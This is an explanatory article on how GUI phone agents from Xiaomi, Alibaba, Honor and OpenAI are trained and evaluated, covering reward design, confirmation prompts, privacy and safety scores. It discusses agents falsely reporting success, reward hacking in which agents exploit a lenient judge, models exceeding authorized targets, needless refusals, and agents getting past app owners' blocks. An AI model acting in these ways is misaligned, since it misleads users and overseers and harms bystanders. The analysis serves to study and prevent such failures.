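To train on a customer's refund, the developer needs both a record of the refund and the state *s* in which the agent acted, because the policy gradient requires both. For a GUI agent, the state includes the screenshot, which may show a friend's message, a colleague's address or children in a family chat. These people have not agreed to share this information, even if the customer has agreed to share the screen.

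Before Google launched its phone automation, T3's *Gemini creeping towards total control of your phone* reported on text in a test version of the Google app. According to that text, if a setting called Keep Activity is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses the screenshots to improve its services. The text also warned users not to enter login or payment details in Gemini chats. The current terms may differ, and "improve" could mean anything from fixing bugs to training a model. A setting like this adds another selection effect, because only people who leave it on contribute data, and the most private tasks may be missing.

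Removing personal details helps, but it can also remove the evidence a judge needs to assess the agent's work. If the task was to message Anna from work, the judge needs the name at the top of the chat to tell whether the agent chose the right Anna.

vivo avoids part of the problem by taking requests from outside sources without the original screens. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes several rounds of anonymisation and a privacy audit, after which the agent carries out the requests on vivo's own phones. This protects bystanders far better, but it also loses the user's reaction and account.

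Alibaba's assistant reads notifications from apps the user has allowed it to monitor. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes this as lighter than continuously monitoring the screen, although a message notification can still contain the sender's words. A developer could in principle keep those words and a record of the user's response on the phone, and use them only to adjust that person's assistant, but training a model shared by millions of people usually means collecting this data from their phones.

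## Turning product needs into changes of reward

Xiaomi, Alibaba and the phone maker Honor have each published a loop that turns an agent's failures into new training data. Developers use the failures to help decide what the agent should practise next and, less often, what the reward should measure.

### One complaint, from log to new model

Suppose a customer asks an agent to add a white kettle to their Taobao cart. The agent finds the kettle and taps "Add to cart", which opens a panel for choosing the colour. The agent mistakes the panel for an advert and closes it. It then opens the cart, doesn't notice that the kettle is missing, and reports success, and the customer complains.

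Xiaomi would find this attempt in its production logs. It also collects failures from automated regression tests, which rerun known tasks on new versions, and from gated rollouts, which give a new version to a limited group first. Xiaomi removes names, phone numbers, account details and order IDs. An annotator then corrects what Xiaomi calls the first key error, which here is closing the panel, by entering the right action (tapping "White"), the type of error and a short reason.

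*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* justifies correcting only the first error, closing the panel, partly by the lower cost. But the customer was probably angrier about the false report than about the closed panel. An agent that closes the panel by mistake should still notice that the kettle is missing, and that correction doesn't teach it to do so.

Xiaomi's second method handles this better. A stronger model (the teacher) briefly takes over after several low-scoring steps. In the kettle example, the teacher would return to the product page, choose white, confirm and hand control back. Because the takeover is short, most of the recording still shows screens that the agent in training (the student) reached by itself. However, a single false report at the end of an attempt that otherwise went well might not trigger a takeover.

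Most of what this loop produces becomes demonstrations:

| Part of the record | Use in training |
|---|---|
| The annotator's corrected action | Demonstration for the step where the error happened |
| The teacher's recovery steps | Demonstrations of getting back on track |
| The student's mistake | Context for the recovery, not an action to imitate |
| The teacher's scores | Trigger for the takeover |

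Xiaomi treats repeated actions in its other recordings the same way. If an agent taps an unresponsive button four times and then goes back, the taps stay in the history, but the model learns to produce only the step back.

Xiaomi says its loop also supplies reward signals, but its account of reinforcement learning doesn't describe the teacher's scores as rewards. A corrected action could still affect the reward indirectly if Xiaomi reuses that step in step-level training, where one check compares the response with the recorded supervision. The report's experiments compare finished models, so they don't show how much the loop contributes.

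A developer can find out whether a complaint calls for a new reward by scoring the failed attempt with the existing one. Suppose a user asked for a white kettle and the agent didn't put one in the cart. If the attempt scores 0, the reward is right and the agent needs more practice or better demonstrations. If it scores 1, perhaps because the reward only requires a tap on "Add to cart", more training would make the problem worse. The developer then has to change the reward, for example to require a white kettle in the cart.

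Some complaints need neither change. For example, a model can act in the wrong shopping app because pages in different apps look so similar. To prevent this, Xiaomi adds the app's name to every screenshot in its data for common tasks.

### Letting models choose the next weakness

Alibaba automates more of the diagnosis. Its analysis agent first separates the model's mistakes from faults in the environment, the task or the verifier, and sends those faults for repair. The agent's findings then determine which weaknesses the next tasks target.

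Alibaba's loop leads to new rewards more directly than Xiaomi's because Alibaba's agents also write verifiers for new tasks whose outcome a program can check. In response to the kettle complaint, Xiaomi would mainly produce a corrected step and a recovery, while Alibaba could produce simulated shopping tasks with option panels and a program that inspects each cart.

Choosing targets this way is also riskier than correcting a single step, because a wrong diagnosis can misdirect a whole round of training. Alibaba tried to automate the entire process but found that current models couldn't do so reliably. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* acknowledges that people still have to do considerable work to monitor the loop and correct its errors.

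### Six recurring mistakes

Alibaba found six kinds of mistake that recur across apps and collected examples of them for a training stage that scores single actions with a weighted sum. The table gives results before and after that stage. The first five rows show success rates on test sets made for each mistake, and the last shows the average reward for rare actions.

| Mistake | Example | Before | After |
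|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar elements | Taps the wrong one of two similar icons | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Sorting and ranking | Opens the oldest message instead of the newest | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| Incomplete quantities | Saves two of three requested songs | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Stopping too early | Fills in a form but doesn't submit it | 81.0% | 86.2% |
| Repeating an action | Keeps tapping a button that does nothing | 72.9% | 82.4% |
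| Avoiding rare actions | Taps where a long press is needed, or guesses instead of asking | 71.5% | 77.9% |

The agent improved most at avoiding repetition. In one task, it had to create an invitation link on the social network Mastodon. Before this training, it kept returning to the profile-sharing icon until it ran out of steps. Afterwards, it recognised that it was on the wrong page and found the right settings through Mastodon's website.

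A developer who chose these targets by how often each action appears in the logs would have missed some of them. Clicking, typing, dragging and other frequent actions make up 80.1% of the actions in Alibaba's data. Asking the user and long presses are among the remaining 19.9%, so mistakes with them barely affect an average over all actions, even though a task may be impossible without these actions. Alibaba raised the share of rare actions in this training to about 40%, and the average reward for frequent actions still rose from 88.3% to 92.3%.

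Counting failed tasks instead of actions helps, but it still doesn't measure the harm each failure does. Alibaba classified every failure of another of its models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on real phones. Misread screens caused 24.7%, pop-ups 18.2% and repeated actions 14.3%. Premature stops were in a leftover category that made up only 7.7%. Suppose that 1,000 failures include 143 loops, which each waste a minute of the user's time, and 20 unsent booking forms, which each take an hour to sort out. The loops waste 143 minutes and the forms 1,200, so the forms deserve attention first even though loops are seven times as common.

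Logs also undercount tasks that customers have given up delegating. If the agent always fails at returning a parcel, people will stop asking, and the failure will appear in the logs less often even though nobody has fixed it. Alibaba partly avoids this by having agents explore apps to find situations that are rare in its existing records, such as screens with several similar icons, and building tasks around them.

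### Honor's two judges

*MagicGUI-RMS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Honor's loop for improving the agent and its judge together. A small judge model, trained on data about phone tasks, assesses each action and proposes another if it classifies the action as wrong. GPT-4o, a general model, then reviews the verdict and chooses between the agent's action and the correction. The chosen action becomes a training example for the agent, and each case where GPT-4o overrules the small judge becomes a training example for the judge.

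In one case, the agent tapped "Confirm Seat Selection" in a cinema app. The small judge accepted this because the button was right for that screen, but GPT-4o detected that the screening was on the wrong date.

Honor ran two rounds with 2,154 attempts in each. The agent's single-step success rate rose from 74.1% to 76.6% and then to 78.6%. Tasks in Honor's agent data average four steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting all four right would rise from 30% to 38%. The true rates may be higher, since Li and colleagues' exact-match score can count a valid alternative as an error.

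The reviewer is the weak point. In Honor's test of judges, GPT-4o alone was right on 33.5% of hard cases. Adding its review to the small judge raised accuracy on those cases from 66.7% to 68.0%, but lowered it on moderately difficult cases from 97.3% to 96.1%. A general model can catch a wrong date that a specialist misses, but it can also wrongly overrule the specialist, and the specialist may then be trained on the mistake. Giving the small judge written knowledge may help more than adding a second judge. When Li and colleagues gave it explicit knowledge of how to carry out the operations, its accuracy on hard cases rose to 96.1%.

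Honor also had to choose how cautious the small judge should be. In training, the judge gets +1 for a right verdict, −0.5 for accepting a wrong action and −0.2 for rejecting a right one. If the judge thinks an action is right with probability *p*, accepting it has the higher expected reward when

$$p - 0.5(1-p) > (1-p) - 0.2p$$

which holds when *p* is above 56%. The heavier penalty for false positives therefore raises the threshold only slightly above 50%. A product team that wanted 90% confidence before an action became a training example would have to raise that penalty from 0.5 to 9.8.

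### When the agent works but is too slow

Speed, cost and the number of questions also matter to customers, but an agent can do poorly on all three without failing a task. The simplest way to include speed is to subtract a small penalty, λ, for every step:

$$R = \text{success} - \lambda \times \text{steps}$$

Suppose the agent knows two ways to buy a kettle. The careful route checks the seller and the cart, and succeeds 95% of the time in 20 steps. The quick route succeeds 88% of the time in 12 steps. Their average rewards depend on λ:

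| Penalty per step | Careful route | Quick route | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 | Careful |
| 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.82 | Careful |
| 0.00875 | 0.775 | 0.775 | Neither |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.76 | Quick |

The preferred route switches at a step penalty of 0.07/8 = 0.00875, where the eight steps saved are worth exactly the seven points of success lost. Over a million orders, the quick route saves 8 million steps and causes 70,000 more failures, or about 114 steps saved per additional failure. If a step takes three seconds, that is just under six minutes of waiting. The quick route is worse for customers if returning a wrong kettle takes longer than that, but it may be better if the task is only to look up a price, so a single penalty can't be right for both tasks.

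Steps are also an imperfect measure of time and cost. After Alibaba trained its agent on the six mistakes, the agent's overall success rate rose by more than 7%. It took 8.4% more steps but used 21.3% fewer reasoning tokens. A team that counted only steps would miss the token savings and conclude that the agent had become less efficient. If the success rate rose by seven percentage points and an average attempt had taken 20 steps, the gain would outweigh the extra steps at any penalty below about 0.04 per step.

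Some of the steps that a penalty removes are useful checks. Alibaba's later training on whole tasks made the agent verify its work more often. On desktop tasks from OSWorld, the share of attempts with at least one check rose by 14.7%, and the share of claimed successes that were actually failures fell by 11.2%. If opening the cart and reading it takes two steps, and the penalty is 0.01 per step, this check has to raise the success rate by more than two points to be worth it. It may not help that much on easy tasks, so training would discourage it there, and the agent might stop checking on hard tasks too.

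Developers can often save users time without changing the reward. Alibaba's computer agent can send several actions at once and averages about three per batch. In one attempt, it filled in an email with a batch of 21 actions and stopped where it needed to see the next dialog. The company's phone agent can work on a virtual screen, so customers can keep using their phones while they wait. Neither method eliminates delay, which Alibaba still considers a major obstacle to practical use.

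A product team can also limit the number of steps. On the 117 phone tasks of MobileWorld, Alibaba's agent completed 82.1% with a limit of 50 steps and 85.5% with a limit of 100, a gain of four tasks. The team could decide that this gain isn't worth the longer wait and have the agent hand over to the user at step 50.

Penalising questions is riskier, because a general penalty applies equally to necessary and needless ones. Alibaba was training its agent to ask more often when information was missing, and a general penalty would work against that. A narrower rule could penalise only questions whose answers are in the request or on a screen the agent has already seen.

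### How group training changes the trade-off

The switching point of 0.00875 assumes that training maximizes the average reward. The group-based method commonly used to train GUI agents doesn't do exactly that, because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation.

Consider a group with four careful attempts and four quick ones. In 49% of such groups, all eight succeed. The rewards then differ only by the step penalty, and after division each quick attempt has an advantage of +1 and each careful one −1. The size of the penalty cancels out, so these values are the same whether λ is 0.01 or 0.001. In the other groups, failures mostly favour the careful route, but not by enough to offset this. With λ at 0.001, the average advantage over all possible results is about +0.4 for a quick attempt and −0.4 for a careful one. Training therefore favours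 the quick route, even though the penalty is far below the switching point.

When every attempt fails, the penalty also teaches the agent to abandon hard tasks early. If the agent gives up after five steps in four attempts and keeps trying for 30 steps in another four, the shorter attempts get +1 and the longer ones get −1.

The developer can fix the first problem by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which returns the switching point to 0.00875. Penalizing steps only in successful attempts fixes the second, because a group in which every attempt fails then gives no signal. It also moves the switching point to about 0.0083.

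### Weights, orders and limits

Subtracting a penalty is one case of a weighted sum, in which a large enough gain on one goal can always make up for a loss on another. The developer can prevent this by ranking the goals in a fixed order, with success first and the number of steps used only to break ties, much as Xiaomi's cascade puts its checks in order. The agent then takes the careful route however much time the other would save. But it would also choose a route that succeeds 95% of the time in 20 steps over one that succeeds 94.9% of the time in five, which few customers would want.

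With a constraint, the team sets a limit on one aim and improves the other within it. If the team wants the fewest steps, the careful route is best when it requires at least 90% success, and the quick route is best when it requires only 85%. The team can also limit the average number of steps to 15 and ask for the highest success rate. The best policy then uses the careful route for three orders in eight and the quick one for the rest, and succeeds 90.6% of the time.

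To train with such a limit, the developer can raise λ when the average is above 15 steps and lower it when the average is below. In this example λ would settle around 0.00875. The reward is still a weighted sum, but training finds the weight. A product manager can argue about "15 steps on average" or "at least 90% success" more easily than about a penalty of 0.00875. For payments or messages to other people, a limit on serious errors also prevents the agent from making a few more of them to finish faster.

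Companies publish little about how they make these choices. Alibaba gives the formula for its action reward but not the values of the weights. Honor explains why it penalizes its judge more for accepting a wrong action than for rejecting a right one, but not how it chose the values 0.5 and 0.2. The people who choose such numbers are deciding how many failed orders to accept in exchange for a faster agent, whether or not anyone in the company has discussed it that way.

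### When an improvement breaks something else

All of an agent's habits depend on the same model weights, so a reward for one habit can change another. A step penalty meant for shopping tasks might make the agent skip checks in calendar tasks. Training on new apps can also weaken abilities the agent had before any GUI training.

Alibaba guards against this by mixing a small share of general questions, coding problems and other non-GUI examples into its demonstrations. It found that examples the starting model could already solve preserved old abilities much better than hard examples it had failed. The finished agent scored lower than the starting model on four of 13 general tests. The largest drop, from 48.5 to 44.2, was on QwenClawBench, which is meant to match real users' requests to a personal assistant. The agent's score on a test of computer terminal work rose from 41.1 to 50.1.

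Regression tests can catch a fault in something customers do regularly before customers notice it, but only if the tests cover that task. Alibaba's real-phone benchmark, for example, avoids tasks that depend on a particular past order, cart or bank card, because nobody can restore those reliably before each run. If a developer used it as a regression suite, it wouldn't show whether a new version had become worse at ordering the same coffee as last time. Live apps also change, so the developer should run the old and new versions of the agent in the same period. Otherwise an update to Taobao could look like a fault in the agent.

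Small suites also miss small changes. The table shows roughly how many attempts per version a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and independent attempts:

| Change | Attempts per version |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 95% to 88% | 245 |
| Success falls from 95% to 94% | 8,200 |
| Serious errors rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

Four runs of a 100-task suite could detect the first change on those tasks, but not the other two. An A/B test on customers can easily reach the larger sample sizes the other two need, and it includes the old orders and half-filled carts that a test phone lacks. But to detect the third change, someone has to recognise the serious errors, and customers may not report them for days.

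The developer also has to choose a measure that doesn't improve when the agent gets worse. Suppose that every customer whose order fails tries once more, so that 100 orders lead to 105 requests with the careful route and 112 with the quick one. A team that tracks requests would see almost 7% more use with the quick route and might credit its speed, when the increase comes entirely from customers retrying failed orders.

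## Confirmation, irreversible actions and other people's interests

An agent can avoid many harmful mistakes by asking its user before it acts. Whether it learns to ask depends on how training rewards or penalizes its questions.

### Giving the agent someone to ask

In both Alibaba's and Xiaomi's agents, asking the user is an action the model can choose, alongside tapping and typing. According to *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, Alibaba's agent can use it to request missing information or to get explicit approval before it handles sensitive data, makes a payment or does something else with serious consequences. Xiaomi's agent also has an action for stopping with a stated reason. According to *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, Xiaomi found more than fifty causes of trouble in live use and reduced them to fourteen such reasons. If a payment needs a password or fingerprint, for example, the agent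 should stop and hand back the phone. One of the fourteen, "temporary takeover", only pauses the task until the user has finished a step.

No customer is present during training, so Alibaba adds a "User Agent", a program that can supply missing details in the user's place. It can also obtain explicit confirmation for payments and operations on sensitive data, and hand control to the user when a step needs a human, such as a captcha. The task then resumes from the new screen, so an agent that stops for the handover can still earn the ordinary reward for finishing the task. If a developer instead gave full reward for every stop at a captcha, the agent would gain by running into captchas.

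Payments are harder, because a training run shouldn't spend real money. A developer could score the attempt at the payment page, with 1 for handing the right order over to the user, 0 for stopping too early and a negative score for tapping "Pay" without approval. The program that sends taps to the phone could block that tap, so the agent would get the negative score without spending any money. Alibaba's penalty for wrong sensitive actions is similar but applies to single steps.

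Training with a simulated user can also give an agent bad habits. If the simulated user answers at once, reads every word and never gets annoyed, the agent has almost no reason to limit its questions. Real customers may answer after the login has expired or reply "whatever you think", and a more useful simulated user would sometimes do the same. It would also reject a request for approval that named the wrong recipient, giving the agent a reason to include the recipient's name.

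### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the agent is right with probability *p*, an error costs the user *H*, and an interruption costs *c*. Acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. If the user's answer always prevents the error, asking costs *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

$$(1-p)H > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{H}$$

The table uses invented losses, measured in interruptions (*c* = 1). The last column shows the case where users catch only half of the errors when the agent asks for confirmation.

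| Possible error | *H* | Ask below this confidence | If users catch half of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the wrong song | 2 | 50% | never |
| Puts the wrong kettle in the cart | 5 | 80% | 60% |
| Messages the wrong person | 50 | 98% | 96% |
| Transfers money to the wrong account | 500 | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The developer doesn't have to give the agent this formula, because if a right action scores 0, a wrong one −*H* and a question −*c*, the policy with the highest average reward asks at exactly these thresholds. Cursor's rule for showing code suggestions uses the same idea. This works only if the agent's behaviour reflects how often it is right. An agent that acts as if it were 99.9% sure of a recipient, but is right only 99% of the time, makes transfers with an expected penalty of 5 when the penalty for asking is 1.

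Often the agent can reduce *H* instead of asking. It can save a message as a draft or leave the kettle in the cart. If a delay before sending lowers *H* for a misdirected message from 50 to 5, the threshold falls from 98% to 80%.

The agent can also combine its questions. When a flight is cancelled, Alibaba's assistant compares trains and other flights, then asks the user to approve a finished plan. This way, an agent unsure about four details may interrupt the user once instead of four times.

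The harm from a mistake and the burden of being interrupted both differ between people. A mistaken transfer of 500 yuan annoys one customer and leaves another short of rent. Suppose *H*, the harm from a mistake, is 50 and the agent is 90% sure, so acting has an expected harm of 5. The agent should ask a customer on a sofa for whom the burden of interruption is 1, but not a customer for whom it is 10. Xiaomi's agent also runs on screens in cars, where a question may distract the driver, so the best choice may be to wait until the car has stopped.

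If the reward uses one value of *c* for everyone, the agent will ask some customers for confirmation too often and others too rarely. Letting each customer choose a setting would help. Inferring the setting from past answers is less reliable, because someone who approves fifty requests in a row may trust the agent or may have stopped reading them.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Older studies of phones and browsers give some idea of how much attention users pay to prompts. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants in a laboratory study paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through only a third. In both browsers, users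 clicked through at most a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. So people don't ignore every prompt, and a warning's design probably affects whether they heed it. None of these prompts came from an agent, so the percentages may not apply to agents' prompts.

If users catch a share *d* of the errors that the agent asks about, a question is worth its cost only when

$$(1-p)\,d\,H > c$$

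Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a transfer is correct, with *H* = 500. If it doesn't ask the user, the expected loss is 5. If it asks and *d* = 0.9, the expected loss is 1.5, including the interruption. If twenty questions about songs earlier that day have reduced *d* to 0.3, it is 4.5. The song questions therefore interrupt the user twenty times and also remove most of the benefit of asking about the transfer. A developer who sets *c* from the annoyance of a single prompt will set it too low.

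Unread prompts also affect who gets the blame. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* considers who could have prevented an agent's unwanted purchase. The company running the agent could have required explicit approval, and the user could have refused to let the agent buy things. If the company adds an approval prompt that nobody reads, the agent can still make the unwanted purchase, but the log will show that the user agreed to it. A reward based on that log would count the purchase as a success.

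Products limit prompts in different ways. Engadget reported that Google requires confirmation for any purchase by its Gemini agent and shows a progress bar from which users can stop the task at any time. Alibaba's assistant weighs urgency, consequences, evidence and the effort saved to decide whether to make a suggestion immediately, put it on a to-do list or drop it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "Watch Mode" in which the agent pauses on sensitive sites such as email or banking when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This at least shows that the user is present while the agent works, unlike a quick tap on "Yes" an hour later.

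### How group training can discourage questions

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a tiny step penalty outweigh reliability, and can discourage questions in the same way, even when the penalties for questions and mistakes are set correctly. In the transfer example, with *H* = 500, *c* = 1 and an agent that is right 99% of the time, asking is clearly better because its penalty is 1, compared with an average of 5 for acting without asking.

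Now suppose the agent asks in eight attempts and acts without asking in another eight. In 92% of such groups, all eight unasked transfers are correct, so they score 0 while the questions score −1. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives each unasked transfer an advantage of +1 and each question −1. When one transfer goes wrong, its score of −500 inflates the standard deviation so much that each question gets only about +0.25. Averaged over all groups, a question gets about −0.90 and an unasked transfer +0.90, so training teaches the agent not to ask.

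Without that division, asking a question averages +2 and making a transfer without asking averages −2, so training correctly favours asking. Most of the training signal still comes from the 8% of groups that contain an error, so the agent needs many groups to learn this reliably. The developer can avoid waiting for these errors by directly scoring the decision to ask, on screens already labelled for whether a question is needed.

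### Safety scores and what they leave out

RealMobile includes 16 tasks with impossible goals or actions the agent should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed 2.0 Pro each scored 62.5% on these (ten tasks), and Xiaomi's agent scored 43.8% (seven tasks). With so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 39% to 82% and from 23% to 67%, so the ranking is uncertain.

In *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, this is the weakest area for all six models that complete more than half of RealMobile, which suggests that being good at operating apps doesn't make an agent equally good at knowing when to stop. The report describes it as the weakest area for every model, but its own results contradict that, since Claude Opus 4.6 completes 25% of these tasks and only 10% of the basic ones.

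Alibaba's best-known result, 82.1% on MobileWorld, is little evidence of how well its agent asks users for input, because it covers only the GUI-only part of a benchmark that also supports user interaction. Alibaba's own real-phone benchmark includes requests with missing details, where the agent has to ask or hand over to the user, but the published score doesn't separate them. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists more systematic safety evaluation as future work.

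OpenAI measures confirmation directly. Its first computer-use agent, Operator, already combined refusals, confirmation prompts and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. The successor, ChatGPT agent, asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because the test wrongly marked many of the remaining cases as failures. For the most serious actions the results were better:

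| Test of ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirms before financial transactions | 100.0% |
| Confirms before changing permissions, such as access to a document | 100.0% |
| Confirms before sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Refuses disallowed financial activities, such as gambling | 97.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89.0% |

On the last test, the version of Operator based on the o3 model had refused 98%, so the newer agent was worse.

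OpenAI and Xiaomi also disagree about which actions the agent should refuse. In Xiaomi's RealMobile, an agent asked to buy an annual QQ Music membership succeeds only if it refuses. OpenAI trained its agent to refuse transfers between accounts but to make purchases after confirmation, so an agent that follows OpenAI's rule for purchases would fail Xiaomi's test.

None of these figures accounts for needless questions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of which need approval, and asks before 48 of those and 200 others. Its confirmation rate is 96%, but only 19% of its questions were necessary. An agent that asked before every tap would have a confirmation rate of 100%. A fairer test would use pairs of tasks. For example, the agent could be asked to message Anna on one phone with a single Anna in the contacts and on another with two. To pass, it would have to send the first message without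 asking and ask which Anna was meant in the second case.

Needless refusals require the same kind of test. OpenAI ran ChatGPT agent on a question-answering test for social bias and found that, when the questions contained enough information to answer, most of its errors were mistaken refusals. That test involves no apps, but an agent could also mistakenly refuse to make an ordinary purchase.

OpenAI's newer results concern harmful actions. In realistic browsing and workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as unauthorized transactions or ones that lose data, according to OpenAI. Tenten, a site for developers, gives figures from OpenAI's internal computer-use safety evaluation:

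| Model | Unintended behaviour | With the Auto-Review safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-Review removed about 80% of Sol's unintended behaviour but only 25% of Astra's, possibly because the errors a better model still makes are harder for a reviewer to notice. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested on one model will remove the same share of errors from the next.

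In another test, OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. It reported at the launch that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, in situations chosen to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often a customer's ordinary task goes wrong.

### One error in 100,000 tasks

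Suppose an agent sends money to the wrong person in one of every 100,000 tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, this happens 100 times daily. If the developer trains on 10,000 tasks with 16 attempts each, the error occurs 1.6 times on average in those 160,000 attempts, and there is a 20% chance that it never occurs.

The error barely changes the average reward. Scoring it 0 instead of 1 lowers the average by 0.00001. Even a score of −500 lowers it by only 0.005, as much as losing half a percentage point of ordinary successes. A new version could make twice as many wrong transfers and still have a higher average reward because it succeeds more often at adding items to carts.

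Raising the penalty further doesn't help if the error never occurs in training. The developer has to create situations in which the error is likely, such as a payment page with two contacts of the same name. If the agent errs in 5% of its attempts at such a task, 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one error to learn from. Training also has to include ordinary transfers, or the agent may learn to question every transfer.

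Testing for such a rare error is also hard. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 attempts without a single error. At five minutes each, 100 phones could finish them in about ten days. But someone or something has to recognise any error, and a judge that accepts 9% of failures could miss it. The test also has to resemble customers' accounts, and the developer has to repeat it for each new version of the model. A smaller test provides weak reassurance, even with a perfect result. An agent that asks before all of 1,000 test payments might still fail to ask before 0.3% of payments, or 3,000 in a million.

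Developers can put the most important limits outside the model. The software around the agent can block any payment the user hasn't approved, whatever the model has learned. If the agent would otherwise make 100 wrong transfers a day, a check that stops 99% of them leaves one. The check has to recognise a payment first, which is easier in an app the developer has studied than in one whose interface has just changed.

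At scale, adding up expected costs can also rank many minor errors above a few serious ones. Suppose the same agent plays the wrong song in 1% of its 10 million tasks. With the costs in the first table, the wrong songs cost 200,000 a day (100,000 errors at 2 each) and the wrong transfers cost 50,000 (100 at 500 each), so by this measure the developer should fix the songs first. Many people would disagree, because 100,000 small annoyances don't seem worse than 100 people losing their savings. A developer who shares that view can set a separate limit on serious errors instead of adding every cost together.

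### People affected by someone else's agent

So far *H* has covered only harm to the user, but an agent's errors also affect people who never chose to use it. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it has the right contact for a message about a friend's illness. If a mistake would cause the user a harm of 5, the expected harm is 0.25 and a question isn't worth asking. If it would also cause the friend a harm of 45, the expected harm is 2.5 and the agent should ask. The friend doesn't send the developer a rating, so the reward includes this harm only if someone adds it.

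Public actions have the same problem. In one of Alibaba's demonstrations, the agent watches a Douyin video about weight loss, checks its claims against research and posts a comment correcting them. A good correction helps viewers, but a wrong one harms them and the video's maker, and the user may never find out.

Training can affect other people before any customer uses the agent. One RealMobile task ends with the agent sending a private message on Douyin to Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder. If a developer trained on that task with groups of 16 attempts, Lei could receive 16 messages from a single group. Likes and reviews are less visible, but they can change what an app recommends to others.

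Asking the user to confirm doesn't protect other people when the user benefits at their expense. Suppose 20,000 people a day have an agent reserve tables at three restaurants so that they can decide later. Every user approves, every booking succeeds, and 40,000 tables stay empty unless somebody cancels the extra bookings. A code verifier would score all of these as successes, and the users would probably give good ratings. To protect the restaurants, the developer needs a rule, such as a veto condition for holding more than one table for the same meal. Restaurants and message recipients could report problems that show which rules are missing, but only if they know that an agent was involved.

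### When the app's owner objects

App operators can block an agent they object to, even if they have no way to rate it. In December 2025, ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant operated other companies' apps through the screen. Within days, users reported trouble logging in to Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, and later to Alibaba's apps. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat, then restricted its use in banking and payment apps, some games and schemes that pay users for activity.

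ByteDance argued that the assistant acted only with the user's authorization and left sensitive steps such as payment to the user. Tencent attributed the WeChat problems to existing security measures and denied taking special action against the assistant. The operators' security argument has some merit, since software that can tap anywhere on a phone resembles fraudsters' tools. The operators also have a commercial interest, because an agent that goes straight to a product doesn't look at advertisements.

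In a similar dispute, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon argued that Comet entered accounts without Amazon's permission, disguised its activity as ordinary browsing and put customers' data at risk. It said an agent should identify itself and respect a shop's decision to exclude it. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the customer and should have the same access, and that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising and sponsored results.

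In March 2026 the judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restricts a party before final judgment. Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and the judge treated the two as distinct. An appeals court put the order on hold the same month.

That distinction matters for the reward because only the customer can give permission through a confirmation prompt. Alibaba leaves captchas out of the success rate, which makes sense for measuring the model's skill. But a shop may be using a captcha to refuse access to agents.

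If a developer rewards every completed order and ignores blocked attempts, training favours behaviour that gets past blocks, such as slower taps that look more human. A developer who accepts Amazon's argument would make bypassing a block a veto condition and reward stopping. One who accepts Perplexity's argument would let the agent continue wherever its user could. Xiaomi's captcha rule falls between these positions. The agent stops and the user completes the check, but if the agent then resumes, it is operating in an app whose owner may have been trying to exclude it.

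## How agents exploit a faulty reward

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the developer wanted. Unlike an ordinary error, it persists because the reward reinforces it. An agent that taps the wrong kettle because two listings look alike has made a mistake. If a judge marks the attempt as successful and training then makes that tap more common, the mistake becomes reward hacking. The agent doesn't have to understand the judge or intend to deceive anyone.

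A single attempt can't show whether an agent is hacking its reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of models that solve maths problems, counts wrong answers that follow a particular pattern and that the judge accepts. It measures how far their share has risen since the start of training, which excludes the judge's initial errors. By that standard, Alibaba's finding that its agent often stopped before the final tap isn't evidence of hacking. It would be if training with a reward that accepted such stops had made them more common.

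### How training finds a judge's weak spot

Suppose an agent is learning to order a kettle in an app where it usually fails. It places the order in 1% of attempts. In another 4%, it reaches the order summary and reports success without making the final tap. The judge accepts all of these false reports and rejects every other failure. Because it accepts only about 4% of failures, it would look reliable on a benchmark made from these attempts.

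Training rewards the real orders and the false finishes equally. If both grow in proportion, the results change like this:

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real orders | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| False finishes | 4% | 40% | 80% |
| Other failures | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Attempts the judge accepts | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Failures the judge accepts | 4% | 44% | 100% |

The judge hasn't changed, but its false positive rate rises because the agent has stopped producing the failures that the judge can detect. Real orders also become more common, so the developer may see real progress even though most of the rise in the score comes from false positives. If the agent never placed a real order at the start, the score could reach 100% even if no kettles arrive.

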